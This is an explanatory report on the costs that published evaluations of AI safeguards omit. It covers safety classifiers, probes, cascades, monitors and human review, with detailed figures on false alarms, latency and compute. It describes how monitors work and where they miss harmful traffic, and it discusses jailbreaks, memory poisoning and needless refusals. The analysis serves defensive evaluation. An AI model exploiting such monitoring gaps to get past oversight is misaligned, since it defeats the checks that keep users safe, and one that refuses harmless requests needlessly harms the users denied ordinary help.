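# Omitted deployment costs in comparisons of safer and more capable AI systems

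## How a safer AI system is compared with a more capable one

A company that trains a capable AI model rarely sells it without safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a deployed system does. They can be built into the model or placed around it. A safeguard might keep a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon, or keep an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) from deleting a customer's files. Nearly all safeguards also use computing power, slow down answers, block harmless requests, or take up staff time. A company can't adopt every safeguard, so it needs a way to compare a safer version of its system with a cheaper or more capable one.

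Published comparisons tend to rely on how much harm a safeguard stops and how many points the model loses on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks. They often omit costs that appear only in daily use, and including them may change which safeguard looks best.

### Safety training, automated checks and human review

Safety training changes the model itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential method from OpenAI. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank competing answers from the model. It first trained the model to imitate the examples. It then trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer, and finally adjusted the main model by trial and error so that its answers scored well with the second model. Most of the cost of this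 training comes before release, and a retrained model of the same size costs about as much to run per word as the old one.

Automated checks run separate software alongside the model without changing the model itself. A safety classifier is a smaller system that reads requests or answers and flags those that look harmful. A monitor watches what a model says or does and raises an alert, with or without blocking anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier used at the AI company Anthropic. It checks each answer against the request that prompted it while the model is still writing, and can cut the answer off partway. Such checks have to run on harmless traffic too, because nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) notes that the cost is therefore constant, although the benefit is rare.

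Human reviewers may check what the software has flagged, or they may have to approve an action before the system takes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the second arrangement as "human in the loop". Approval beforehand makes the user wait for the reviewer, while review afterwards avoids the wait but may come too late to prevent harm.

Companies usually combine these measures. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes using human review alongside classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The safety report's term for this layering is defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still hold. Layering complicates the comparison because a classifier prevents nothing extra when it blocks a request the model would have refused anyway. The company should therefore consider how much protection and cost each new layer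 adds to the existing ones.

### Harm stopped against score lost

Researchers measure harm stopped by running a set of harmful requests or attacks against the system with and without the safeguard and counting how many succeed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, for example, that the company's first classifiers of this type cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Researchers measure score lost by running both versions of the system on an ordinary benchmark and subtracting one result from the other. These measures are appealing because a laboratory can run both tests before it has any customers and present the results in a simple table.

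In some fields, papers often omit even how much a safety measure lowers a system's score. Bhowmik studied the memory of AI agents, where an attacker can plant text that the agent stores and later treats as fact. Bhowmik found that most papers proposing a defence report the share of attacks that get through, but only a few add a single figure for how useful the agent remains. The loss can be large. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, false alarms from one attack detector cut the usefulness score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

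A safeguard can also interfere with an agent's work while its benchmark score holds steady. Bhowmik ran four memory defences on long conversations that contained no attack. One of them asked a model to judge each retrieved memory before the agent could use it. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 3.8, so comparing accuracy alone would show no measurable loss. Yet the defence withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. It also added 3.0% to the amount of text the agent's model had to process. The experiment was small (five conversations and one main model), and those percentages probably wouldn't carry over to another system.

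Some developers now pair a safety score with the rate of needless refusals instead of an exam score. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on how safely it handles unsafe requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones, and reports an improvement on that pair of measures. Needless refusals are closer than an exam score to what a customer would notice, but both measures concern the content of the answers, not computing power or waiting time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of filters for language models, gives a fuller comparison by scoring the filters on security, efficiency and usefulness together.

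### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe one. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to act as people intend.

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In 2017 the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one careful and one cutting every corner. According to Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. Yudkowsky had no measurements and argued from analogy with rockets, hospital equipment and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited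 Yudkowsky with the idea. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to get developers to accept it or to reduce it through technical work.

With language models, researchers could measure the tax, and they did so using benchmark scores. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On programming problems, the prompt made small models worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of predicting missing words, it slightly lowered performance at every size. Ouyang and colleagues then found that their training method lowered scores on several reading, question-answering and translation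 tests, and called this an example of an alignment tax. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in some of the model's original kind of training.

Askell and colleagues' prompt did not lower the largest models' scores on the programming tests, but it would still have made them more expensive to run, which test scores don't measure. The prompt was 4,600 words long, and a model has to process all of them again with every request unless engineers take special steps. They also take up room in the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. The team saw the problem and trained versions of the models to behave as though the prompt were there, which removed the running cost. People comparing the two versions preferred the one with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

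*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, then one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team, widened the idea of an alignment tax to include three kinds. A performance tax is any drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, the model from Ouyang and colleagues' paper, had cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the essay the team could get a pretty good model in three.

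Leike also proposed a better unit for the performance tax than benchmark points. Suppose the aligned model does worse at some task, but catches up if it spends more computing power on each answer. The extra computing power is then the size of the tax. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. Leike's other example has the model write four answers on 10% of tasks, which the essay counts as a 40% tax. A reader's comment on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, corrected the sum. The other 90% of tasks still cost the usual amount, so the total is

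0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.30

times the original, a tax of 30%.

This way of counting puts lost quality and running cost on one scale, which a difference in test scores can't do. It works less well for a filter that blocks a harmless request, since the user sees no answer however many the model writes. Leike did note that refusing legitimate uses may add to the performance tax, and that standard benchmarks miss some of what makes a model usable. The wages of people who review flagged exchanges after release are harder to classify, because they aren't a loss of performance and they recur for as long as the service runs, whereas Leike's development tax is mostly money spent before release.

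The comparison also depends on how much safety was gained in return for the tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) handles this by fixing a safety target and then measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it. A company choosing between real products can seldom make such a clean comparison, because the options usually differ in both safety and cost.

### An invented example: checks X and Y

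The numbers in this example are made up. A service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, each consisting of one request and its answer, and 10 of them are harmful. The company can afford to add only one of two automated checks.

| | Check X | Check Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Added inference cost | 24% | 1% |
| Exchanges wrongly flagged | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check flags, so X has a recall of 90% and Y of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags as harmful. Both rates are low, but because there are almost a million harmless exchanges, X wrongly flags about 3,800 a day and Y about 500.

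Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful. It is 9 out of about 3,809 (0.24%) for X and 8 out of about 508 (1.6%) for Y. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though more than 99.6% of harmless exchanges pass, because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before any filtering, is only 10 in a million. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful and X worked exactly as well as before, it would catch 9,000 of them, wrongly flag about 3,760 harmless ones, and have a precision of about 71%.

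False positive rates also depend on what counts as one case. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard for AI agents, counts an agent's whole run as one case and treats the run as flagged if the safeguard steps in at least once. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of single steps and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless 50-step runs. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know what counts as a case in each.

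Inference cost is the price of inference compute, the computing power a system uses each time it answers, as distinct from the power used to train it. If the service needs 100 chips to run the model with no check, it needs roughly 24 more for X and one more for Y. Latency is the time a user or program waits before or during an answer. *DreamGuard* measures latency for the check alone, as the time between receiving the input and returning a decision. Latency and computing power needn't rise together. A check that uses a lot of computing power may delay nobody if it runs alongside the model, while one that uses little adds a wait to every exchange if the answer is held until the check finishes. The table doesn't include latency for X or Y, or reviewers' time.

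X catches nine harmful exchanges a day and the other check catches eight, so X is better if harm stopped is the only measure. Including the benchmark score would probably not change that result. Neither check alters the model, and if X flagged benchmark questions at the rate it flags ordinary traffic, it would block about four in a thousand, a loss of at most 0.4 points. The score would be likely to differ much only on a benchmark full of questions on sensitive subjects, where a check might wrongly flag far more of them. A company looking at the usual two figures, harm stopped and benchmark score, would therefore see that X catches one more harmful exchange a day with almost no loss in score.

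The running costs and flag rates of X and Y resemble those Anthropic published for two generations of its classifiers, but the catch rates do not. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the newer, cheaper system was also more robust. Testers found about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the older design. The invented example gives the more expensive check the better catch rate because otherwise Y would be better on every line of the table, and the company would have nothing to decide.

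## Which costs published evaluations report and which they omit

According to *SoK*, tests of filters often overlook computing cost, delay and wrongly blocked requests. Most recent papers do now report delay and some kind of error rate on harmless prompts. Very few report how a filter behaves on live traffic or the cost of having people check what it flags.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records which of ten earlier works on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, measured needless refusals, lost performance and inference cost. Needless refusals were measured most often, and none of the ten appears to be marked as measuring inference cost. That may be a little harsh on SelfDefend, one of the ten. *SoK* describes it as running its check while the main model works so that it adds very little delay. Its designers had evidently considered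 inference cost.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) provides a narrower count, covering six published defences for AI agents that use outside tools. Three papers gave a usable false positive rate, two gave none, and one gave figures for its attack-testing software instead of the defence. The three usable rates can't be compared because each depends on something different: the threshold, the underlying model, or which protections the researchers had switched on. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) counts flaws more broadly across security research on language models, but it doesn't help much here because its five most common flaws concern data, prompts and models, not cost.

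The table below covers five papers, two of which come up again later. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial and open filters, and *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector of misbehaviour by AI models.

| | Added computing | Delay | False positives | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | Chip memory | Average | Rate on test prompts | No |
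| Kuamr and colleagues | No | Average | Combined score on test prompts | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text processed, energy | Change from baseline | Refusal rate on test prompts | No |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | Share of requests needing a second model | Median, mean, 95th percentile | Two rates on test prompts | Share of requests referred, but not the time |
| Guo and colleagues | Calls, text processed, dollars | Median, 90th and 99th percentiles | Combined scores on test prompts | No |

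All five report delay, but none measures false positives on live traffic. The closest they come is testing on prompts that people wrote for some other purpose, such as the 1,000 safe queries from the Open Assistant project that Zhang and colleagues used. Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ is an exception, as it gives a refusal rate from production traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter built for production use, points to one reason such figures are rare. Operators can easily log how often a filter blocks something, but they can't calculate its false positive rate until someone has labelled a sample of requests.

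These papers come disproportionately from researchers interested in cost, so the field as a whole probably reports less about it.

An evaluation can measure a cost without reflecting it in its recommendations. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter left scores on reasoning tests almost unchanged and added very little computation, and they suggest it as a default for general-purpose assistants. In their tests, however, models using the filter fully refused 42.9% to 44.9% of the Open Assistant queries, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. The filter also hardly changed how often the models complied with unsafe requests (on Llama, the rate went from 7.5% to 7.0%).

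### *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*

Kuamr and colleagues argue that no filter can minimise missed harm, lost usefulness and inconvenience to users all at once. They compared three architectures:

- filters sold as a service, which give each text a risk score and block anything above a threshold;
- small classifiers built on BERT, an older and lighter kind of language model;
- large models such as GPT-4o acting as judges, with a short instruction, a detailed one, or one that makes the model reason step by step first.

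The team ran the filters on attacks and on harmless prompts, including some that looked harmful, such as medical or legal questions containing alarming words. They scored each filter by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Selected results show the trade-off and its limits.

| Filter | F1 on harmless prompts that look harmful | F1 on one set of attacks | Average delay on harmless prompts |
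|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's service | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Guardrails AI's service | 0.917 | 0.619 | 0.36 s |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Mistral Large, short instruction | 0.951 | 0.782 | 1.34 s |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step reasoning | 0.825 | 0.842 | 8.86 s |

Azure scored perfectly on the harmless prompts but let through most of the attacks. Making Mistral Large reason before judging improved its score on these attacks, but it also raised more false alarms and took more than six times as long, which fits the "no free lunch" hypothesis. However, Enkrypt AI's service beat Guardrails AI's on all ten of the paper's test sets and was also faster. On these results, a customer could have switched from Guardrails AI to Enkrypt AI without a trade-off. The hypothesis may therefore hold among the best filters but not across the whole market.

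The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose product was among those they scored. Their measure makes false alarms look rarer than they are. If every prompt in the harmless set really was harmless, an F1 of 0.920 means the filter flagged about 15% of them. The paper doesn't report dollar prices or estimate review time.

### How test design hides cost

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for a small filter, but its main test set had 369 violations and only 238 harmless items, so that rate reflects a single mistake. With so few harmless items, the true rate could plausibly be anything from below 0.1% to above 2%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that means roughly 700 to 23,000 false alarms daily.

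A high share of harmful cases also inflates precision, as it did for the invented check X. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go against their instructions, reports that about 60% of the best monitor's alerts were correct. In its test set, agents went against their instructions in 8.1% of runs, a share the paper treats as realistic. If they did so in one run in a thousand, and the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

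Padding can also make harmless cases easier for a filter to classify correctly. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own filter and found that about two thirds of their 5,000 test records were texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. The filter flagged 21.2% of a group of harmless texts when they were presented alone, but 3.2% of the same texts in a wrapper.

The choice of threshold can also make published results too optimistic. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger a flag. When researchers choose the threshold on the test data, a customer can't expect the same result on new data. Guo and colleagues measured this gap for a detector called Jev. Its median F1 over 31 benchmarks was 0.706 with the default threshold and 0.849 with the best threshold for each benchmark, chosen afterwards on the same items. Ten labelled examples per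 benchmark were enough to reach 0.793, but labelling them takes work.

A well-chosen threshold can also stop working well when the main model changes, and a single test before release would miss this. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines the problem in probes, very small classifiers that use the main model's internal activity instead of running a second model. The study keeps a probe's threshold fixed while the main model changes, and counts the probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

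Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting how well a detector ranks cases, usually as the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. This measure is useful for research, but an operator can't use it to work out how many requests the system will block. On one test of hijacked instructions, Jev ranked cases correctly about 95% of the time, yet its F1 at the default threshold was 0.095.

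Published error rates can also omit how often a system refers requests to a person. The filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a request, block it, or refer it to a person. Its false positive rate for the same run is 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if only blocks do. Neither figure shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all requests, which would rule it out for most services. Adding a second model to examine some of the referrals cut that share to 38.6%, but it also cut the system's speed from 83.6 requests a second to 1.2. The two versions have identical error rates when referrals count as flags. Tests of control protocols (sets of rules for checking and limiting an AI's work without assuming that it can be trusted) also tend to take the amount of human checking as given, so they leave out its cost.

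Averages can also hide delay. *Persona Guardrail*'s checks took under a tenth of a second for 90% of requests at every load tested, but the slowest 1% exceeded that limit once traffic reached 30 requests a second. An average can even make a filter look faster because it blocks tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical surroundings, one filter appeared to speed up the agent, with harmless tasks taking 0.91 times as long as before. This was probably because blocked tasks end early, as the same filter raised false alarms on 18.39% of cases. Measuring delay only on tasks that the filter lets through would avoid this problem. The slowest filter tested made tasks take 20.4 times as long. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) avoids relying on averages by comparing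 the 95th percentile of response times, the time within which 95% of answers arrive, with and without the safeguards.

Combining measures into a single score can obscure costs that a paper has measured. *SoK* scored 13 filter set-ups on five measures: successful attacks, attacks the filter failed to flag, delay, chip memory and false positives. It rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged the five with equal weight. Prompt Guard, a very light classifier from Meta, came first, although it failed to flag about 60% of attacks. A version of Llama Guard that checks answers came second, although it reduced successful attacks only from 23.7% to 22.5%. The filter with the fewest successful attacks came last because it was slow and used a lot of memory.

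Those rankings depend heavily on the weights. If the two security measures together count for half, the two efficiency measures for a quarter and false positives for a quarter, the answer-checking version of a filter called WildGuard moves from fourth place to first. A company with ample computing power and concerns about legal risk would want different weights from a small start-up, and it can apply them only if the evaluation reports the separate figures. *SoK* reports them and states that the best choice depends on the setting.

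### Cost-controlled capability benchmarks

Comparisons of methods are also unfair if one method gets much more computing power than another. Kumar and colleagues' tables compare a judge that reasons for nearly nine seconds with a classifier that answers in a twentieth of a second. The scores don't show whether a larger classifier, or several copies voting, would have matched the judge.

Capability researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared elaborate coding agents with simple methods, such as running the model again when its program failed the example tests. The simple methods were about as accurate, and one of the elaborate agents cost more than fifty times as much. The team concluded that agent benchmarks should plot accuracy against cost in dollars, so that readers could see which agents were worth their price and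 which scored higher only because they made more attempts.

Some capability benchmarks now report cost alongside performance. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows the cost of running each agent beside its accuracy, and the ARC Prize Foundation lists a cost per task beside scores on its reasoning puzzles. *SoK*'s comparison is the nearest equivalent for filters, though it reports seconds and memory instead of money. Safety comparisons need more than a price per run. A coding agent's wrong answers lower its accuracy score, but a filter's false alarms don't affect the share of attacks it stops, and the computing bill doesn't include the time people spend investigating them.

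### An itemised bill: the Jev paper

Guo and colleagues' September 2026 tests of Jev come closer to a full account of costs than most work on detectors. TypeSafe AI sells Jev, and the researchers list only universities or independent status as their affiliations. Jev reads an exchange and answers many questions about it in one call, giving a probability for each answer. The team used it to look for ten kinds of failure, including flattery, deception and leaks of private information, across 44 benchmarks.

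According to an appendix, the study made 23,411 calls with an average of 11.4 questions each, and 0.12% of the calls failed. The median delay was 0.313 seconds, with 90% of calls finishing within 0.55 seconds and 99% within 1.86 seconds. At TypeSafe's price of $0.042 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the calls cost $2.27 in total.

The paper's headline result is that Jev costs 63 times less than the models that usually judge such benchmarks. One pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30 with Jev and $18.96 with the usual judges at list prices. Because some of those judges were expensive models, the researchers also repriced every judge at the rate for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. Jev was then 12 times cheaper if it answered only one general question per case, and 6 times cheaper if it answered all the questions. When it answered all the questions, the saving on the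 median benchmark was only 1.5 times, and the judge was cheaper than Jev on five of the 19 benchmarks. Most of the total saving came from four benchmarks whose judges need many calls.

This is good practice, because readers can substitute other prices and recalculate the total. But the $2.27 covers only the cost of running the detector. Guo and colleagues found that median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3% when they kept only the half of Jev's decisions in which it was most confident, and they suggest sending the least confident ones to another model or a person. The $2.27 excludes these second reviews, which up to half of the cases would need. A company would also have to pay for the labelled examples used to set the threshold and for dealing with false alarms.

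### The case for leaving cost out

There are decent reasons for some of these omissions. Early research tests whether a method works at all, and a slow prototype may lead to a cheap product, as happened between the two generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Requiring every new idea to be affordable when published would discourage work that later proves useful. University researchers usually have no live traffic to test on and no review team to time. Prices also change so quickly that a dollar figure can mislead within a year. The Jev comparison shrank from 63 times to 6 with a different judge and no change in technology.

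These reasons for omission are strongest for dollar figures and weakest for basic counts. The number of calls, the amount of text processed and the delay on specified hardware don't change when a supplier changes its prices, and anyone can convert them into money later. After a test, researchers already know how many harmless cases their filter flagged and how many it referred to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say the researchers whose papers they reviewed could publish the share of cases blocked, allowed and referred from records they already hold.

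Early research is also no longer an excuse once a paper recommends a filter for use, because people who follow that advice will have to deal with the filter's drawbacks. A filter that rejects more than 40% of ordinary questions isn't a sensible default, however little computing power it needs.

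## Computing power and delay added by safety checks

A safety classifier that is itself a language model has to process the same text as the model it guards. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A classifier a quarter of the main model's size therefore needs about a quarter of the computing power to read the same text, and it adds about 25% to the computing bill if it reads every request and answer.

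Anthropic's early figures are close to this estimate. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the added inference cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku filters the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic puts it at 23.7% for its first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. These classifiers are trained on examples that Anthropic's models generate from a "constitution", a written set of rules that might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals.

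These percentages depend on the main model as much as on the classifier. A Haiku-sized classifier that adds 25% to the cost of running a model four times its size would add about 100% for a model its own size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

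A company can save money by shrinking the classifier, but smaller classifiers tend to make more mistakes. It can also run the large classifier on only part of the traffic, or reuse calculations the main model has already done, and Anthropic's second generation of classifiers does both.

### The four systems in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper

Cunningham and colleagues started from what they call the last-generation system, which used two classifiers. One, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked the user's request. The other, built on a smaller model, checked the answer without access to the request.

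They first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, also built on Haiku, which checks the answer against the request in batches of tokens. The software saves its computation on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to repeat it for each batch. Even so, the system used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers too.

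To reduce computation, the team built a cascade, in which a first check that uses little computing power passes only suspicious cases to a second that uses more. The first stage was an internal model about a third the size of the second, a new exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange goes to the second stage instead of being refused. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

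The team then looked for a first stage that would need very little computation. As a model processes each token, its layers produce thousands of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a harm score. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to stop an answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the team estimates that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

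On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier testing, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging their scores worked better than either alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The production-grade system combines these parts. A probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier also reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have blocked without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

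The paper compares all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here is a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100.0% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
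| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses the least computing power and has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the evidence for the vulnerability rates is much weaker than the evidence for computing use. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system, two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, five in 569,000 on the cascade and one in 198,000 on the final system. If the final system had been as weak as the last-generation system, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The team also changed the test questions and the payments to testers partway through the project. The final system is probably no weaker than the last-generation system, but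 the counts alone don't establish that it is stronger.

### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the average cost of a two-stage cascade:

cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

They calculate the escalated share from harmless traffic only, on the assumption that harmful requests are a negligible part of the total.

Let the cost of running the second stage on one exchange be 1. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much and escalates 10% of exchanges, so

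0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that. With a probe in front, the first term almost disappears. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the total is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055,

which is about eight times less than 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same 77% and the same eightfold saving.

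The formula also shows where further computing power could be saved. In the cascade with two language models, escalating fewer exchanges would help little, because the computing power used could never fall below 0.333. With the probe, computing power is almost proportional to the escalation rate, so halving the rate would nearly halve it. However, it could nearly double if users began asking twice as many questions on sensitive subjects.

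The cascade accounts for only part of the reduction in computing power. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing power than the original exchange classifier, but by the formula, the cascade alone would reduce it by a factor of only 2.3. Most of the rest came from newer models and more efficient software, which the team estimates cut the second-stage classifier's own computing needs by a factor of three. (Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives about 7 instead of 5.4, so some of these figures must be approximate.) A company that adopted the cascade without the other improvements would get less than the 5.4-fold reduction.

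A cascade also limits how many harmful exchanges the system can catch, because anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first stage therefore needs very high recall. The usual way to get it is to lower the first stage's threshold, but this raises the escalation rate and the computing power used.

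Google DeepMind has tested the same design. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models instructed to do the same. They mainly measured a weighted error rate, which treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, and the team's chosen probe scored 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent only uncertain cases to Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error rate, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into Gemini products.

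The Google results also suggest that an operator applying the formula should measure the share of text escalated, because the share of exchanges can give a very different answer. One of the team's cascades sent 8% of prompts to the larger model, which by the formula should use about a twelfth as much computing power as sending everything. If that cascade is also the one that used a fiftieth as much, the escalated prompts must have been much shorter than average. This is plausible, since some of the test prompts ran to more than 900,000 tokens.

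Probes can still be expensive to develop. Older designs worked badly on very long prompts, and training a probe on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training one on short prompts. They avoided most of that expense by designing probes that worked on long prompts even when trained on short ones.

### Choosing the baseline

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four systems. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the last generation and about eightfold compared with the cascade, so a company already running a cascade would get only the eightfold reduction.

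The choice of baseline matters even more for refusals. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05% with the new ones. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 research. When the team retested a last-generation system for the new paper, it refused 0.073% of production queries. Measured against that rate, the drop is about 32%, or 230 fewer refusals per million queries instead of 3,300.

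Different thresholds may explain much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. For the new comparison, the team set the previous-generation system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The traffic and the main models had also changed since 2025. The retested figure is the better baseline for the new design because it comes from the same study.

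Two of the systems that use more computing power than the final, production-grade system refused fewer queries. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the cascade 0.036%, compared with 0.050% for the final system. Moving from the cascade to the final system saves seven eighths of the computing power but adds about 140 refusals per million queries.

A rough calculation allows those two changes to be compared. If the last-generation system increased the main model's computing needs by 23.7%, the cascade would add 6.6% and the final system 0.8%. The difference, 5.8% of the main model's computing power, is enough to answer about 58,000 of every million queries. Keeping the cascade would therefore use as much computing power as about 410 ordinary queries for each extra refusal it avoided. Many companies would not accept that for a casual chatbot, but a hospital or a biology laboratory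 might, depending on how much a wrongly blocked request disrupts its staff's work.

The rates may include some correct refusals. The paper reports the share of all production queries that the system flagged, but Anthropic's announcement describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two measures differ little if harmful queries are as rare as in the invented example of checks X and Y.

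### Figures from OpenAI and Dario Amodei

Two other published figures seem to show how much AI companies spend on these checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some launches, the share of total compute used for this reasoning was "as high as 16%". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers the company uses to block help with biological weapons are, in some models, "close to 5% of total inference costs".

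Both figures are shares of a total that includes the safeguard, while Anthropic's 23.7% is an increase over the total without it. Dividing a share by the rest of the total converts it to the same kind of increase. OpenAI's figure becomes 0.16 / 0.84, or 19%.

| Safeguard | Published figure | Added to cost without it | Share of total with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% added | 23.7% | 19.2% |
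| Safety Reasoner, highest case | 16% of total | 19.0% | 16% |
| Classifiers in some Claude models | About 5% of total | 5.3% | 5% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1% added | 1% | 1% |

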